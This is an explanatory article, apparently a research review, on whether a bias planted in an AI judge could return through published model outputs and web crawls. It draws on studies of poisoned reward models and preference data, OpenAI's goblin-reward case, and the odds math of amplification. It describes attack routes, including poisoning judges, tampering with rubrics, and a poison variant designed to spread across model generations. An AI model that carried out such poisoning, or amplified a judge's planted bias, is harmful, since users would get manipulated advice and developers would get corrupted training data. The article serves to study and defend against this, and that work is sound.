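# Can a bias planted in an AI judge return through model outputs published on the web?

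## How a judge's bias could come back through the web

To build a chatbot, companies first train a language model to continue text, using an enormous copy of the public web, and then train it further on judgments about which answers are better. People originally made those judgments. Now they often come from an AI judge, a language model that scores or ranks answers so that developers can use the results to train a different model.

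If someone plants a preference in the judge, the model trained on its scores may learn that preference. People publish what the model writes, later web crawls collect it, and developers train the next model on it. It is uncertain whether a planted bias could persist through this whole cycle, and whether it would weaken or strengthen in the process.

### Learning from the web, then from preferences

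Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses by far the most text. Much of that text comes from a crawl, a collection of public web pages that automated programs download in bulk. The model guesses each next word or word fragment in the crawl, and training adjusts it slightly after each guess. It learns to imitate what people and, increasingly, other models have written, including which product names tend to follow words of recommendation.

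A base model, meaning one that has only been pretrained, already ties particular brands to advice. Parikh (2026) demonstrates this in *How Language Models Learn Taste* with Tulu 3, an open model whose makers released a version from every training stage. The base version continued "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples, but it continued "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10 of 20.

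Developers then show the base model example conversations, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing them. Preference training follows. Its raw material is a preference dataset: a collection of prompts, each with two or more answers and a record of which answer won. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters pick the winner. Developers fit a reward model to these records. It takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a number $r(x, y)$, chosen so that the probability of the winning answer $y_w$ beating the losing answer $y_l$ is

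$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model towards high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. There are shortcuts. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers to a prompt and keeps the top scorer, which can then serve as training text. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains on winning and losing answers directly.

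*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) points out that a preference record shows which answer won but not why. If the better-written answers in a dataset also tend to mention a certain brand, the reward model cannot distinguish good writing from the brand name and may learn to reward both.

### When a model does the judging

Human raters are slow and expensive, so reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces them with a model and keeps the rest of the pipeline. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge as a function that takes one or more answers plus a context (instructions, criteria and perhaps worked examples) and returns a score, a ranking or a choice. A reward model is one kind of judge, and a general-purpose chatbot with a scoring prompt is another.

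Developers routinely use AI judges to choose the winning answers in preference data. According to Parikh, 22 models supplied candidate answers for Tulu 3, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated them, and the top-rated answer became the winner. For OLMo 3, another open model, an AI judge decided half of the preference pairs. For the other half, the developers took a larger model's answer as the winner and a much smaller model's answer as the loser, without a judge comparing them.

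Replacing people with a model changes the kind of error that gets in. Human raters disagree with one another, and many of their mistakes cancel. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) contrasts this noisy but fairly unbiased feedback with AI feedback, which is consistent and therefore passes on a flawed principle just as consistently. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) puts the same thought in a formula:

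$$R_{\text{AI}}(x) = R^*(x) + \delta(x).$$

The judge's score is the true quality $R^*$ plus a fixed bias term $\delta$, such as a taste for long or confident answers.

Even a judge that nobody has tampered with seems to influence the models trained on its ratings. Parikh looked at cases where GPT-4o recommends a different brand from the one Tulu's base model favours, and found that DPO moved Tulu's picks towards GPT-4o's brand by 8 points (90% interval 2 to 14). The effect is modest and comes from a single-author preprint, and Parikh had to query the current GPT-4o instead of the version that rated the data. Surprisingly, the preference data has little to do with brands. In 260,000 OLMo 3 pairs, a search for requests for product advice found only three winning answers that named the brand models tend to pick, and Tulu's data has about as few. A judge may pass on some of its preferences even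 if the brand never appears in the training pairs.

### A judge that likes one kettle

Imagine a kettle maker called Brenmoor that has a few web pages, so models mention it occasionally. Someone tampers with a judge so that it gives extra credit to any answer that praises Brenmoor. In the survey's notation, $\delta$ is now positive for the few answers that praise Brenmoor and zero for almost all others.

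The bias could go unnoticed because it mainly affects close contests, and a test of the judge's general accuracy may include no questions about kettles. If the extra credit is 1 point and the judge's verdicts follow the probability formula above, an answer that praises Brenmoor beats an equally good rival about 73% of the time instead of 50%. If that answer is 3 points worse than its rival, it wins about 12% of the time instead of 5%.

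Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, measured a very similar effect. They poisoned preference data so that reward models would favour praise of a named entity; the six targets included Coca Cola and Pfizer. On ordinary pairs from a dataset of helpful answers, the poisoned reward models agreed with the human choice about 72% of the time, the same as the clean one. But in 95% of pairs they preferred praise of the target to the reply people had originally favoured, compared with 31% for the clean reward model. A language model trained on their scores picked up the bias. In most of the experiments, a single round of best-of-N training could double the frequency of the intended mentions, though the language model had also seen poisoned answers during its own fine-tuning, so the increase was not due to the reward model alone. The models tested are small and old by today's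 standards, but the direction of the effect is what one would expect.

*BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks on a judge by how much access the attacker has. An attacker might publish web text that the judge's builders later collect, work as a dishonest annotator on its training data, or distribute a judge whose weights already carry the bias. In the paper's tests, attacks with more access had more severe effects. Bias could also enter through the judge's rubric, the written criteria it applies. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) argues that changing the rubric can shift a judge's preferences while leaving its benchmark results intact, and that any model trained on the resulting labels absorbs the shift.

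### Five links

With Brenmoor as the cargo, the loop looks like this:

1. *Biased judge.* The judge scores answers that praise Brenmoor higher than they deserve.
2. *Released model.* A developer trains a model on those scores and releases it. Asked about kettles, it recommends Brenmoor more often than it otherwise would.
3. *Published text.* People put its answers into blog posts, buying guides, shop pages and forum replies, mostly without a label.
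4. *New crawl or preference dataset.* A later crawl picks up some of those pages, or someone building a preference dataset uses the released model's answers as candidates.
5. *Next model and next judge.* Developers train a new model on this material, and they build a new judge from the new model or from the new preference data.

One full pass through the loop is a generation, and any step can fail. The judge can reward praise for a brand only if some candidate answer contains it, so it cannot favor a brand that no model mentions. The released model may rarely show its preference, because few people ask about kettles. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) reports the same problem in ordinary poisoning attacks, where planted content seldom reached the next model through machine-written training data because the prompts used to produce that data rarely touched the poisoned topic. A brand is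 more likely to come up than a secret trigger phrase, since people ask for product advice without prompting from an attacker, but it is still a tiny part of what a model writes.

### The web route and the dataset route

Biased text can come back by two routes, and they work differently enough to need separate treatment.

On the web route, model outputs that users publish enter web crawls and become pretraining data. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) starts from the concern that future models will learn from web text partly written by earlier models. The praise of Brenmoor appears in this data as plain text, with no score attached, and the next base model learns to imitate it along with all the other text about kettles. The main obstacle is dilution, because the biased model's output is mixed with human reviews, older pages and text from other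 chatbots. If enough of it remains in the training data, it can affect both the next model and its judge, because the judge is usually built from a base model too.

The dataset route does not require a web crawl. Builders of preference datasets collect a pool of candidate answers from existing models. As Roe and colleagues note, earlier models may also rank the answers. A popular released model could therefore supply a noticeable share of a pool like Tulu's, far larger than its share of text on the open web could be. Unlike web text, each answer in the pool also receives a verdict. If the new judge has no planted bias and no other preference among kettle brands, answers praising Brenmoor should win and lose about equally often, and the next model would not learn to favour the brand.

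That reassurance fails when the biased model also writes better answers than its rivals in the pool. An unbiased judge may choose those answers for their quality, but the preference records don't include the reason, so a model trained on them can also learn to favour Brenmoor. Hahm and colleagues tested this mechanism with a model built so that its better answers tended to contain an irrelevant keyword. Raters who did not favour the keyword still produced a dataset that did. Clean models trained with a reward model fitted to that dataset then used the keyword more. The experiment did not test whether the bias could spread through published text or to a later generation of models.

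### Lasting is easier than growing

Suppose the first biased model praises Brenmoor in 20 of every 100 answers about kettles. If its successor does so in 5, the bias has decayed; if in 20, it has persisted; and if in 35, it has amplified. Real measurements are noisier, so researchers have to decide how large a rise counts. Roe and colleagues score each trait from 1 to 100 and count a rise as amplification only when a model from the fourth round or later scores at least 15 points higher than the first biased model.

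For a loop like this one to be self-reinforcing, as people often describe it, the returning text must make each new model or judge favour Brenmoor *more* than the last one did, not just keep the bias at about the same level. Copying alone will not achieve this. If half of the kettle advice in the new crawl comes from the biased model and the other half praises Brenmoor once in 100 answers, a model that copies this mix faithfully will praise Brenmoor in roughly 10 of 100 answers, half the old rate. Something else has to strengthen the bias in each generation, and the obvious candidate is a judge that has picked up the preference from the returning material.

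A rising rate of bias also doesn't prove that the bias came back through the web. If the developer keeps using the original poisoned judge, each new model can pick up the bias directly from it, and the rate may climb even if none of the old model's output returns. Isolating the effect of returned text would require training two copies of the next model, identical except that only one learns from that text. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) asserts that ordinary social biases compound across model generations through text and feedback data. The commentary cites studies in which newer models show more bias, but newer models also differ from older ones in size, training method and much else, and it offers no test that isolates the effect of returned text.

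### No one has published the whole loop

Searches of the preprint server arXiv in October 2026 found no experiment that follows a bias from a poisoned judge through a web crawl to a later judge. A company may have run one privately, or someone may have reported one elsewhere. Cost may explain the gap, since a faithful test would require pretraining at least two base models on crawls that differ only in what the biased model wrote.

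The evidence comes from studies of separate links in the chain. Baumgärtner and colleagues cover only the step from judge to model. Research on models that learn from their predecessors' text over many rounds is older. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) studied this process as the "self-consuming training loop", but much of that research concerns model collapse, a general loss of quality and variety, and involves no attacker. Roe and colleagues plant specific traits, such as sycophancy and pessimism about Nvidia's share price, and follow them through successive models, but they don't poison a judge, and each model's training text comes directly from its predecessor. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tracks a planted fondness for owls through ten generations, with filtered number sequences as the only training text. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with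 Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) studies malicious selection over repeated rounds, but its experiments use small images of things like aeroplanes.

Combining these results into one loop requires assumptions about quantities that nobody has measured together, including the share of a web crawl or response pool that the biased model would write. The closest thing to an example outside the laboratory is a tendency to mention goblins that OpenAI documented in its own models.

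## A documented case at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of bringing up goblins to a reward used to train one of the chatbot's optional personalities. It also describes how reusing the model's own answers as training data could strengthen such a habit. Nobody planted the preference, and OpenAI reused the answers internally rather than collecting them from the web. But the account follows a skewed reward through several released models and into the training data of a later one, which is more of the loop than most laboratory studies cover.

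### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

OpenAI first counted the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in ChatGPT's answers in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across both words a few times asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These are relative increases. If one answer in 10,000 had contained "goblin" before the launch, fewer than three in 10,000 would have contained it afterwards. OpenAI did not find the increase especially alarming.

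The use of "goblin" was harder to overlook in GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. According to Gizmodo, some users complained that the word appeared in "almost every conversation". Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists examples from users, including the explanation "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

This time OpenAI looked at which users were getting the goblin mentions. People could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the Nerdy one had its own system prompt, background instructions that the model receives before a conversation. The instructions were to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI argued that a general internet fashion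 would have spread more evenly.

Many people first heard about the goblins through an attempt to suppress them. GPT-5.5 came out in April, and the built-in instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, included this line: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless the user's question clearly calls for it. Willison (2026) quoted the line on 28 April, and OpenAI published its explanation the next day.

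### A reward for nerdiness

The part of the Nerdy prompt that OpenAI published asks for playfulness and does not mention goblins, so the company searched its training process for something that favoured them. Using Codex, it compared the reward scores of answers its models had written during reinforcement learning, setting those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" against answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

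That percentage counts datasets, not individual answers, as Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* correctly reports. In roughly three out of four collections of training tasks, answers with a creature word scored higher, presumably on average, than answers without one. OpenAI did not say how much higher.

OpenAI also did not say what produced the scores. Mother Jones describes human evaluators ranking the answers, but OpenAI's account mentions none. A reward for something as vague as nerdiness probably came from a model acting as a judge.

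Some form of the habit probably existed before the reward. In *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), the language blogger Ace Linguist searched old chats and found "gremlin" in a GPT-4o conversation from November 2024 and "goblin" in a chat from March 2025, months before GPT-5.1. The blogger guesses that the words came from Tumblr and Reddit, where users call themselves goblins and gremlins, and whose content OpenAI reportedly arranged to train on in 2024. One person's chats cannot show how common the words were, but OpenAI also says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

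### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To check whether the effect was limited to those answers, it tracked mentions of goblins and gremlins during training, with and without the prompt. Mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same relative proportion. For example, if goblin mentions rose from 1 in 100 Nerdy answers to 10 in 100, a matching rise elsewhere might be from 1 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000, which is still rare but ten times as common as before.

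Some spillover is to be expected, because the same model produces all the personalities and a system prompt is only extra text at the start of the conversation. Training that makes "little goblin" more likely after one prompt adjusts weights that the model also uses after every other prompt.

Figures from ChatGPT in everyday use are less tidy. PC Gamer, in an article also called *Where the goblins came from*, reports how goblin mentions changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 under each personality:

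| Personality | Change in "goblin" mentions | Multiple of the GPT-5.2 level |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient and Professional | decrease | below 1 |

Kerns (2026), in *OpenAI explains why ChatGPT was obsessed with goblins for a while*, reports that goblin mentions rose nearly 40-fold across ChatGPT as a whole. That figure seems to be for the Nerdy personality alone, since the total could hardly have risen so much if mentions rose far less under every other personality.

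A 64% rise in the default personality is far from "the same relative proportion". The two comparisons may still be compatible, because OpenAI's training comparison tracks mention rates during training, whereas the table compares two finished models that could differ in many other respects, under prompts that themselves encourage or discourage playful language. Even so, the habit of mentioning goblins seems to have spread mainly to styles that resemble the Nerdy one, and mentions fell for people who had asked for brisk, professional answers.

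### Answers that become training data

OpenAI also describes a way for a habit to pass from one stage of training to another. Developers can collect the answers that a model writes during reinforcement learning, called rollouts, and use them for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The resulting loop has five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
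2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive verbal tic.
3. The tic becomes more frequent in the model's rollouts.
4. Developers use those rollouts for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes even more inclined to produce the tic.

A tic can spread at the fourth step even if nobody likes it, much as the irrelevant keyword did in the experiment by Hahm and colleagues.

Another developer saw steps 2 and 3 happen with random text. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes short bursts of random tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that interrupted a model's reasoning and were unrelated to the text before them. When a burst occurred in an answer that earned a reward, training was likely to reinforce the burst too. Nothing in the report suggests that the reward favoured the bursts themselves. OpenAI's reward, by contrast, gave creature words higher scores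 in most datasets, so it should have reinforced them more consistently.

When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The goblin and gremlin examples are the most direct sign that the habit had entered a later model's training data, but they are weak evidence. OpenAI did not report how many there were, how they compared with the data for earlier models, or which model had written them. Some training text would mention goblins anyway, since people ask about fantasy games.

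### The repair, and why GPT-5.5 missed it

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, after launching GPT-5.4, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. But removing a prompt does not change the model. If two thirds of the mentions appeared under the Nerdy prompt, removing it should eliminate most of them at once, even if the model's tendency to produce them is just as strong. To address the tendency itself, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered training data that contained them.

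Those changes came too late for GPT-5.5, because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. Employees who tested the model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added the instruction that later became public. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the model. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the model to mention the creatures.

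It is not publicly known whether the full repair worked on later models. Web searches in October 2026 found no follow-up from OpenAI and no goblin counts for models newer than GPT-5.5. New counts would also be harder to interpret, because people have written a lot about ChatGPT and goblins on the web since the story came out, and later models can learn from that text.

### The reward or the reused text?

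OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, yet the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. The reused answers could explain this. So could the old reward, which OpenAI had not yet identified when GPT-5.5's training began and which may have affected the model directly. GPT-5.5 may also have started from the weights of an earlier model and inherited the habit that way, but OpenAI has not said whether it did.

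The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* states as fact that a feedback loop during training spread the habit to other modes, but OpenAI's evidence does not establish this. The company measured mentions with and without the Nerdy prompt and concluded that the wider habit came from the Nerdy training. It published no measurement of how much the reused answers added.

Comparing two models that differ only in the reused text would show whether that text contributed to the bias, but OpenAI has not published such a test. OpenAI's fix doesn't answer the question either, because the company removed the reward and filtered the data together. Even if the next model never mentioned a goblin, that wouldn't show which change had worked.

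A small version of the test would be fairly cheap. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) shows how to make suitable data. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered 10,000 user messages under the first line of the Nerdy prompt plus an instruction to include a goblin every time, and only the answers that complied were kept. Because the goblins come from an instruction rather than a reward, this kind of data could test steps 4 and 5 of OpenAI's loop but not the first three.

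### Goblins compared with kettles

Even if the reused answers did strengthen the habit, they reached training much more directly than praise for Brenmoor would through the web. In the loop OpenAI describes, rollouts go straight into fine-tuning as examples for the model to imitate, without a user having to publish them or a crawler having to find them among billions of other pages. The case therefore provides little evidence about the web route. It is closer to the dataset route, although there the biased answers would also have to pass from one company to another.

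The loop OpenAI described also does not include a later judge. The company warned that preference data can also spread a rewarded verbal tic, but it reported finding creature words only in fine-tuning data, and it did not report that any later reward had learned to favour goblins. By OpenAI's account, the model changed, and the faulty reward stayed in place until someone removed it.

The case probably understates how hard a planted bias would be to detect. Goblins are conspicuous and funny, users complained about them in public, and OpenAI could inspect every reward it had used. It still needed at least four months from the first count to find the cause. A model that recommends Brenmoor slightly too often would be harder to notice, because its answers would look like ordinary shopping advice.

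Outsiders had trouble detecting even the goblin habit. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post from the days before OpenAI's explanation, quotes Arena, a service that tests chatbots with the public, as confirming the trend in its own traffic, where no instruction suppressed mentions of the creatures. The post also describes an attempt to reproduce the habit by questioning the models directly, ten times per question. Asked for a creature starting with G, GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" five times and GPT-5.5 never did. An open question about fantasy and adventure produced two goblins in 50 answers across five models. The post treats these results as evidence against preference training as the cause, with a correction added after OpenAI published its explanation. The habit appeared in metaphors, and questions with one-word answers leave no room for them. Ace Linguist had never seen a goblin in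 Codex and attributed this to always addressing it in an authoritative tone.

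## How often the released model shows the bias

The bias can return only through published text, so its return depends on what the released model writes in ordinary use. The expression rate is the share of a model's ordinary outputs that show the planted bias. Researchers who study poisoning more often report the attack success rate, which is the share of their chosen prompts on which the model does what the attacker wanted.

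The two numbers can be far apart. Suppose a model recommends Brenmoor in 90% of its answers about kettles, and one question in 10,000 is about kettles. A test made of kettle questions would give an attack success rate of 90%. Out of a million ordinary answers, though, 100 would be about kettles and 90 would recommend Brenmoor, which is an expression rate of 0.009%. In general, if a fraction $q$ of questions touches the topic, the expression rate is

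$$E = q\,p_{\text{on}} + (1-q)\,p_{\text{off}},$$

where $p_{\text{on}}$ is how often the bias shows in answers on the topic and $p_{\text{off}}$ how often it shows in all other answers. An attacker can push up $p_{\text{on}}$, but users decide $q$ by what they ask.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) is typical in measuring bias on chosen prompts, scoring how often a model prefers a promoted entity to a rival. When the poison made up 0.1% of the training text, the smallest base model preferred the promoted entity 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on example conversations cut that gap from 18.6 points to 7.4, and the larger models kept less than 15% of the original effect. A judge's bias enters later, during preference training, so less training follows that could weaken it. These percentages don't measure how often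 an ordinary user would come across the promoted entity. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) comes closer to measuring this, because it reports the percentage of all test-set responses that mention a target phrase.

### From a score bonus to a rate

How far can a biased judge move the rate? There is an exact answer for an idealized version of preference training. For each prompt $x$, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes

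$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second is the penalty for differing from the starting model $\pi_0$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the new model's answers, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

*EXACT* (2026) includes a short derivation of the solution. At the optimum, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another can't raise the total, which forces $r(x,y) - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ to be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

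$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

with $Z(x)$ there only to make the probabilities add up to 1. Training takes the starting model's habits and reweights them towards high scores.

Now let the judge add a bonus $b$ to any answer that praises Brenmoor. Each of those answers gains an extra factor $e^{b/\beta}$ and no other answer does. Add up the probability of all the answers with praise, divide by the probability of all those without, and $Z$ cancels. The odds of praise have grown by

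$$G = e^{b/\beta},$$

the odds factor. This assumes that the two kinds of answer score equally well apart from the bonus. If they don't, $G$ still gives the exact ratio between the odds under the biased judge and the odds that the same training would have produced under a clean one.

Suppose a model praises Brenmoor in 2% of its answers about kettles, and $b/\beta = 2$. Multiplying the original odds of 2 to 98 (about 0.0204) by $e^2$ (about 7.39) gives new odds of about 0.151, which is a rate of 13%.

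| Starting rate | $b/\beta = 1$ | $b/\beta = 2$ | $b/\beta = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 5% |
| 2% | 5% | 13% | 53% |
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 93% |

The result depends heavily on $\beta$. With a bonus of 1 point, the size that made Brenmoor win 73% of close contests, the model recommends Brenmoor 13% of the time if $\beta$ is 0.5 and more than 99% of the time if $\beta$ is 0.1. So a judge whose bias looks mild in head-to-head comparisons could produce a model that hardly ever recommends another kettle. If the starting rate is zero, it stays at zero however large the bonus. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how, as $\beta$ approaches zero, the model concentrates on the highest-scoring answers among those the starting model could already give.

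Repeating the training has a similar effect to lowering $\beta$. If a developer trains against the same judge several times, starting each round from the latest model, each round multiplies the odds by $G$. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that $k$ such rounds have the same ideal solution as one round with $\beta/k$. Three rounds at $b/\beta = 2$ would take Brenmoor from 2% to 89% before any of the model's outputs were published.

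In best-of-N sampling, even a judge that always prefers answers with praise can pick one only if at least one of the N candidates contains it. A single round can therefore raise the rate of praise to at most $1 - (1 - p_0)^N$, where $p_0$ is the starting rate. With 32 candidates, that maximum is 48% from a starting rate of 2%, and 3% from a starting rate of 0.1%.

### How well the formula describes real training

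Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a more general result for any yes-or-no feature of an answer. The feature they studied was agreement with a user's false belief. In terms of this section's $\beta$ (theirs is the inverse), training multiplies the odds of the feature by the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers with the feature, divided by the same average over answers without it. With a constant bonus, this ratio becomes $e^{b/\beta}$. Without a constant bonus, a few answers with very high scores can dominate one of the averages, and the feature may become more common even though it scores worse on average.

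They also tested the direction of the effect. For each question containing a user's mistake, they had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they applied best-of-N sampling, agreement rose with N on those questions and fell on the others. This supports the predicted direction but doesn't test the size of the effect, which a figure like 13% depends on.

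The ideal optimum also accounts for every possible answer, however rare, while real training learns only from the answers it draws. If the starting model praises Brenmoor once in a million answers and training draws 100,000 answers, there is about a 90% chance that none of them contains the praise. In that case the judge can't reward it, although the formula would still predict that the praise becomes more common.

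The formula also treats each prompt separately. Applied strictly, it implies that a judge's bias about kettles would not affect a model that saw no kettle questions during preference training. In practice, training on some prompts changes behaviour on others, as when OpenAI's models mentioned goblins outside the Nerdy personality, but nobody has a formula for how much. Applying the formula to an average starting rate can also give the wrong result. If the starting rate is 4% for half of kettle questions and zero for the other half, the average is 2%. With $b/\beta = 2$, the overall rate rises to 12%, not the 13% that the formula gives for a 2% start.

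Another assumption is that the bonus doesn't depend on the rest of the answer. In the experiment by Hahm and colleagues, the keyword gained from appearing in better answers. Praise that makes an answer clumsy would instead lose some of its bonus.

Baumgärtner and colleagues ran three rounds of best-of-32 training on 24 combinations of target, sentiment and dataset, and counted how often the top-ranked reply mentioned the target in the intended tone. For praise, the final rate was 95% or more of test prompts for all six targets on one dataset and four of six on the other. For criticism, it was 3% or less in five of the attempts. These figures don't quite measure how often a user would see the bias, because they count only the reply that the poisoned judge ranked highest, and a user gets just one reply, without that ranking. The poisoned fine-tuning had also raised the rate before the three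 rounds began.

The starting rate seems to matter about as much as the formula implies. Every attack succeeded when the fine-tuned model already produced the target mention in more than 5.3% of its samples. Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that someone who can poison only the judge would probably need a target at least that common. The evidence for this is limited, because success above 5.3% doesn't establish failure below it, but an obscure kettle maker is still harder to promote this way than Coca Cola.

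### Topics, triggers and styles

A planted bias can depend on a topic, as the Brenmoor bias depends on kettles, or on a trigger, a word or phrase that switches it on. It can also be a matter of style, such as long answers or frequent mentions of goblins. Suppose each kind of bias shows in 13% of the answers where it can appear. If one question in 10,000 is about kettles, a million answers will include about 13 with the topic bias and 130,000 with the style bias. None will show the triggered bias if the trigger is secret and no user types it.

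Attackers who use triggers want the bias to appear only when triggered, since a model that behaves normally for everyone else is hard to catch. *PoisonBench* (2024), a benchmark for poisoned preference data, judges an attack that inserts a brand name partly by whether it leaves the model's helpfulness and harmlessness intact. But a bias that rarely appears is close to useless for reaching a new judge through the web, because few published outputs would contain it.

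A low expression rate limits how much biased text people can publish, but when the bias concerns a single topic, that text is diluted only by other writing on the same topic. Thirteen recommendations per million answers are negligible in a whole crawl, but there isn't much new writing about kettles on the web. Whether the biased text is enough to bring the bias back depends on how much unbiased text on the topic surrounds it.

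### Poison that did not spread, and poison that did

*Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* measures both numbers on the same models. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a few thousand examples, 2% of them poisoned in the main comparison. They then gave it ordinary queries from the same public datasets and measured the share of its answers that contained the planted content. This share, which they call the infection rate, is an expression rate for machine-written training data.

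Ordinary queries rarely touch the poisoned topics. In an analysis of more than four million queries from general instruction, alignment and reasoning datasets, the share that did ranged from 0.00% to 0.24%, depending on the topic and dataset. Even an attacker who poisons 40% of the first model's training data doesn't control what the next developer asks it. According to the paper, the rarity of these queries is why infection rates stayed below 0.1% even at high poisoning rates.

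The paper's own tables are less clean than that summary. At a 2% poisoning rate they list infection rates of up to 1.10% for ordinary attacks:

| Planted content | Success on chosen prompts, ordinary attacks | Infection rate, ordinary attacks | Infection rate, spreading version |
|---|---|---|---|
| False value for a mathematical constant | 84–100% | 0.22–1.10% | 0.16–62% |
| Praise for one technology company | 0–5% | 0.02–0.06% | 0.36–88% |
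| Negative replies after a trigger | 25–100% | 0.00–0.45% | 53–71% |
| Refusals after a trigger | 54–100% | 0.00–0.40% | 26–79% |

The false constant shows the gap most clearly. One attack made the model repeat it on every chosen prompt, but it appeared in only 0.22% of ordinary answers. The 1.10% figure is higher than the share of on-topic queries in any dataset examined, so the poisoning probably also affected some answers on other topics.

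The row on praise for a company is the most like Brenmoor, but its low infection rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ordinary attack succeeded on at most 5% of prompts even when they were chosen. A model that hardly learned the bias would probably show low infection whatever people asked it.

The last column shows results for a version of the attack that the researchers designed to spread. In most of its configurations, more than half of ordinary answers contained the planted content, although only 2% of the training data did. This version often did worse on the prompts the attack was meant for. The count may overstate the harm, since it includes any answer that contains the planted words. In one printed example, the model gives the false value of the constant and immediately corrects it.

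The spreading version also affected later models. Over five generations, each fine-tuned on answers from the one before, its success held steady and in places rose, while the success of ordinary poisoning dropped sharply after the first generation. The paper shows these results in a graph without listing the values, and describes the spreading version's success on later models as comparable to its success on the first poisoned model.

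The only defence in its tables is a filter that looks for sudden jumps in how predictable a text is. It caught 87.2% of poisoned samples in the crudest form of the attack and 29.2% in a better disguised one, while wrongly flagging 13.6% of clean samples. Because the test was balanced between poisoned and clean samples, it understates the problem of false alarms. If 2% of a dataset were poisoned in the disguised form, only about 4% of the flagged samples would really be poisoned.

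### What carries over to a poisoned judge

These researchers poisoned a model's training examples without involving a judge, but the point about queries still applies. However a model acquires a preference for one kettle, it can recommend that kettle only when kettles come up or when the preference affects its answers on other topics.

The high infection rates from poisoned examples don't carry over so easily to a biased judge. Poisoned examples train the model directly on the wanted text, while a judge can only score answers the model produces. A judge could in principle add a bonus to answers on any topic that mention Brenmoor, but models hardly ever mention kettle makers when asked about tax law. Raising the rate of such mentions from one in a million to one in a hundred would take an odds factor of about 10,000, or $b/\beta$ of about 9. That value isn't absurd when $\beta$ is small, but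 training would rarely sample an answer with a mention for the judge to reward.

The 0.24% figure may not generalize well either. It comes from research datasets full of instructions and mathematics, and people who use a chatbot for shopping presumably ask about brands more often. The same share also represents different numbers of answers depending on the size of the dataset. It is 12 answers in a run with 5,000 queries, but more than 2,000 in the full set of 939,343 queries on which it was measured. Ordinary attacks did not survive a second generation in small runs, but this is therefore only moderate evidence that they would fail in a web-sized one.

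### Is a bias that spreads easier to notice?

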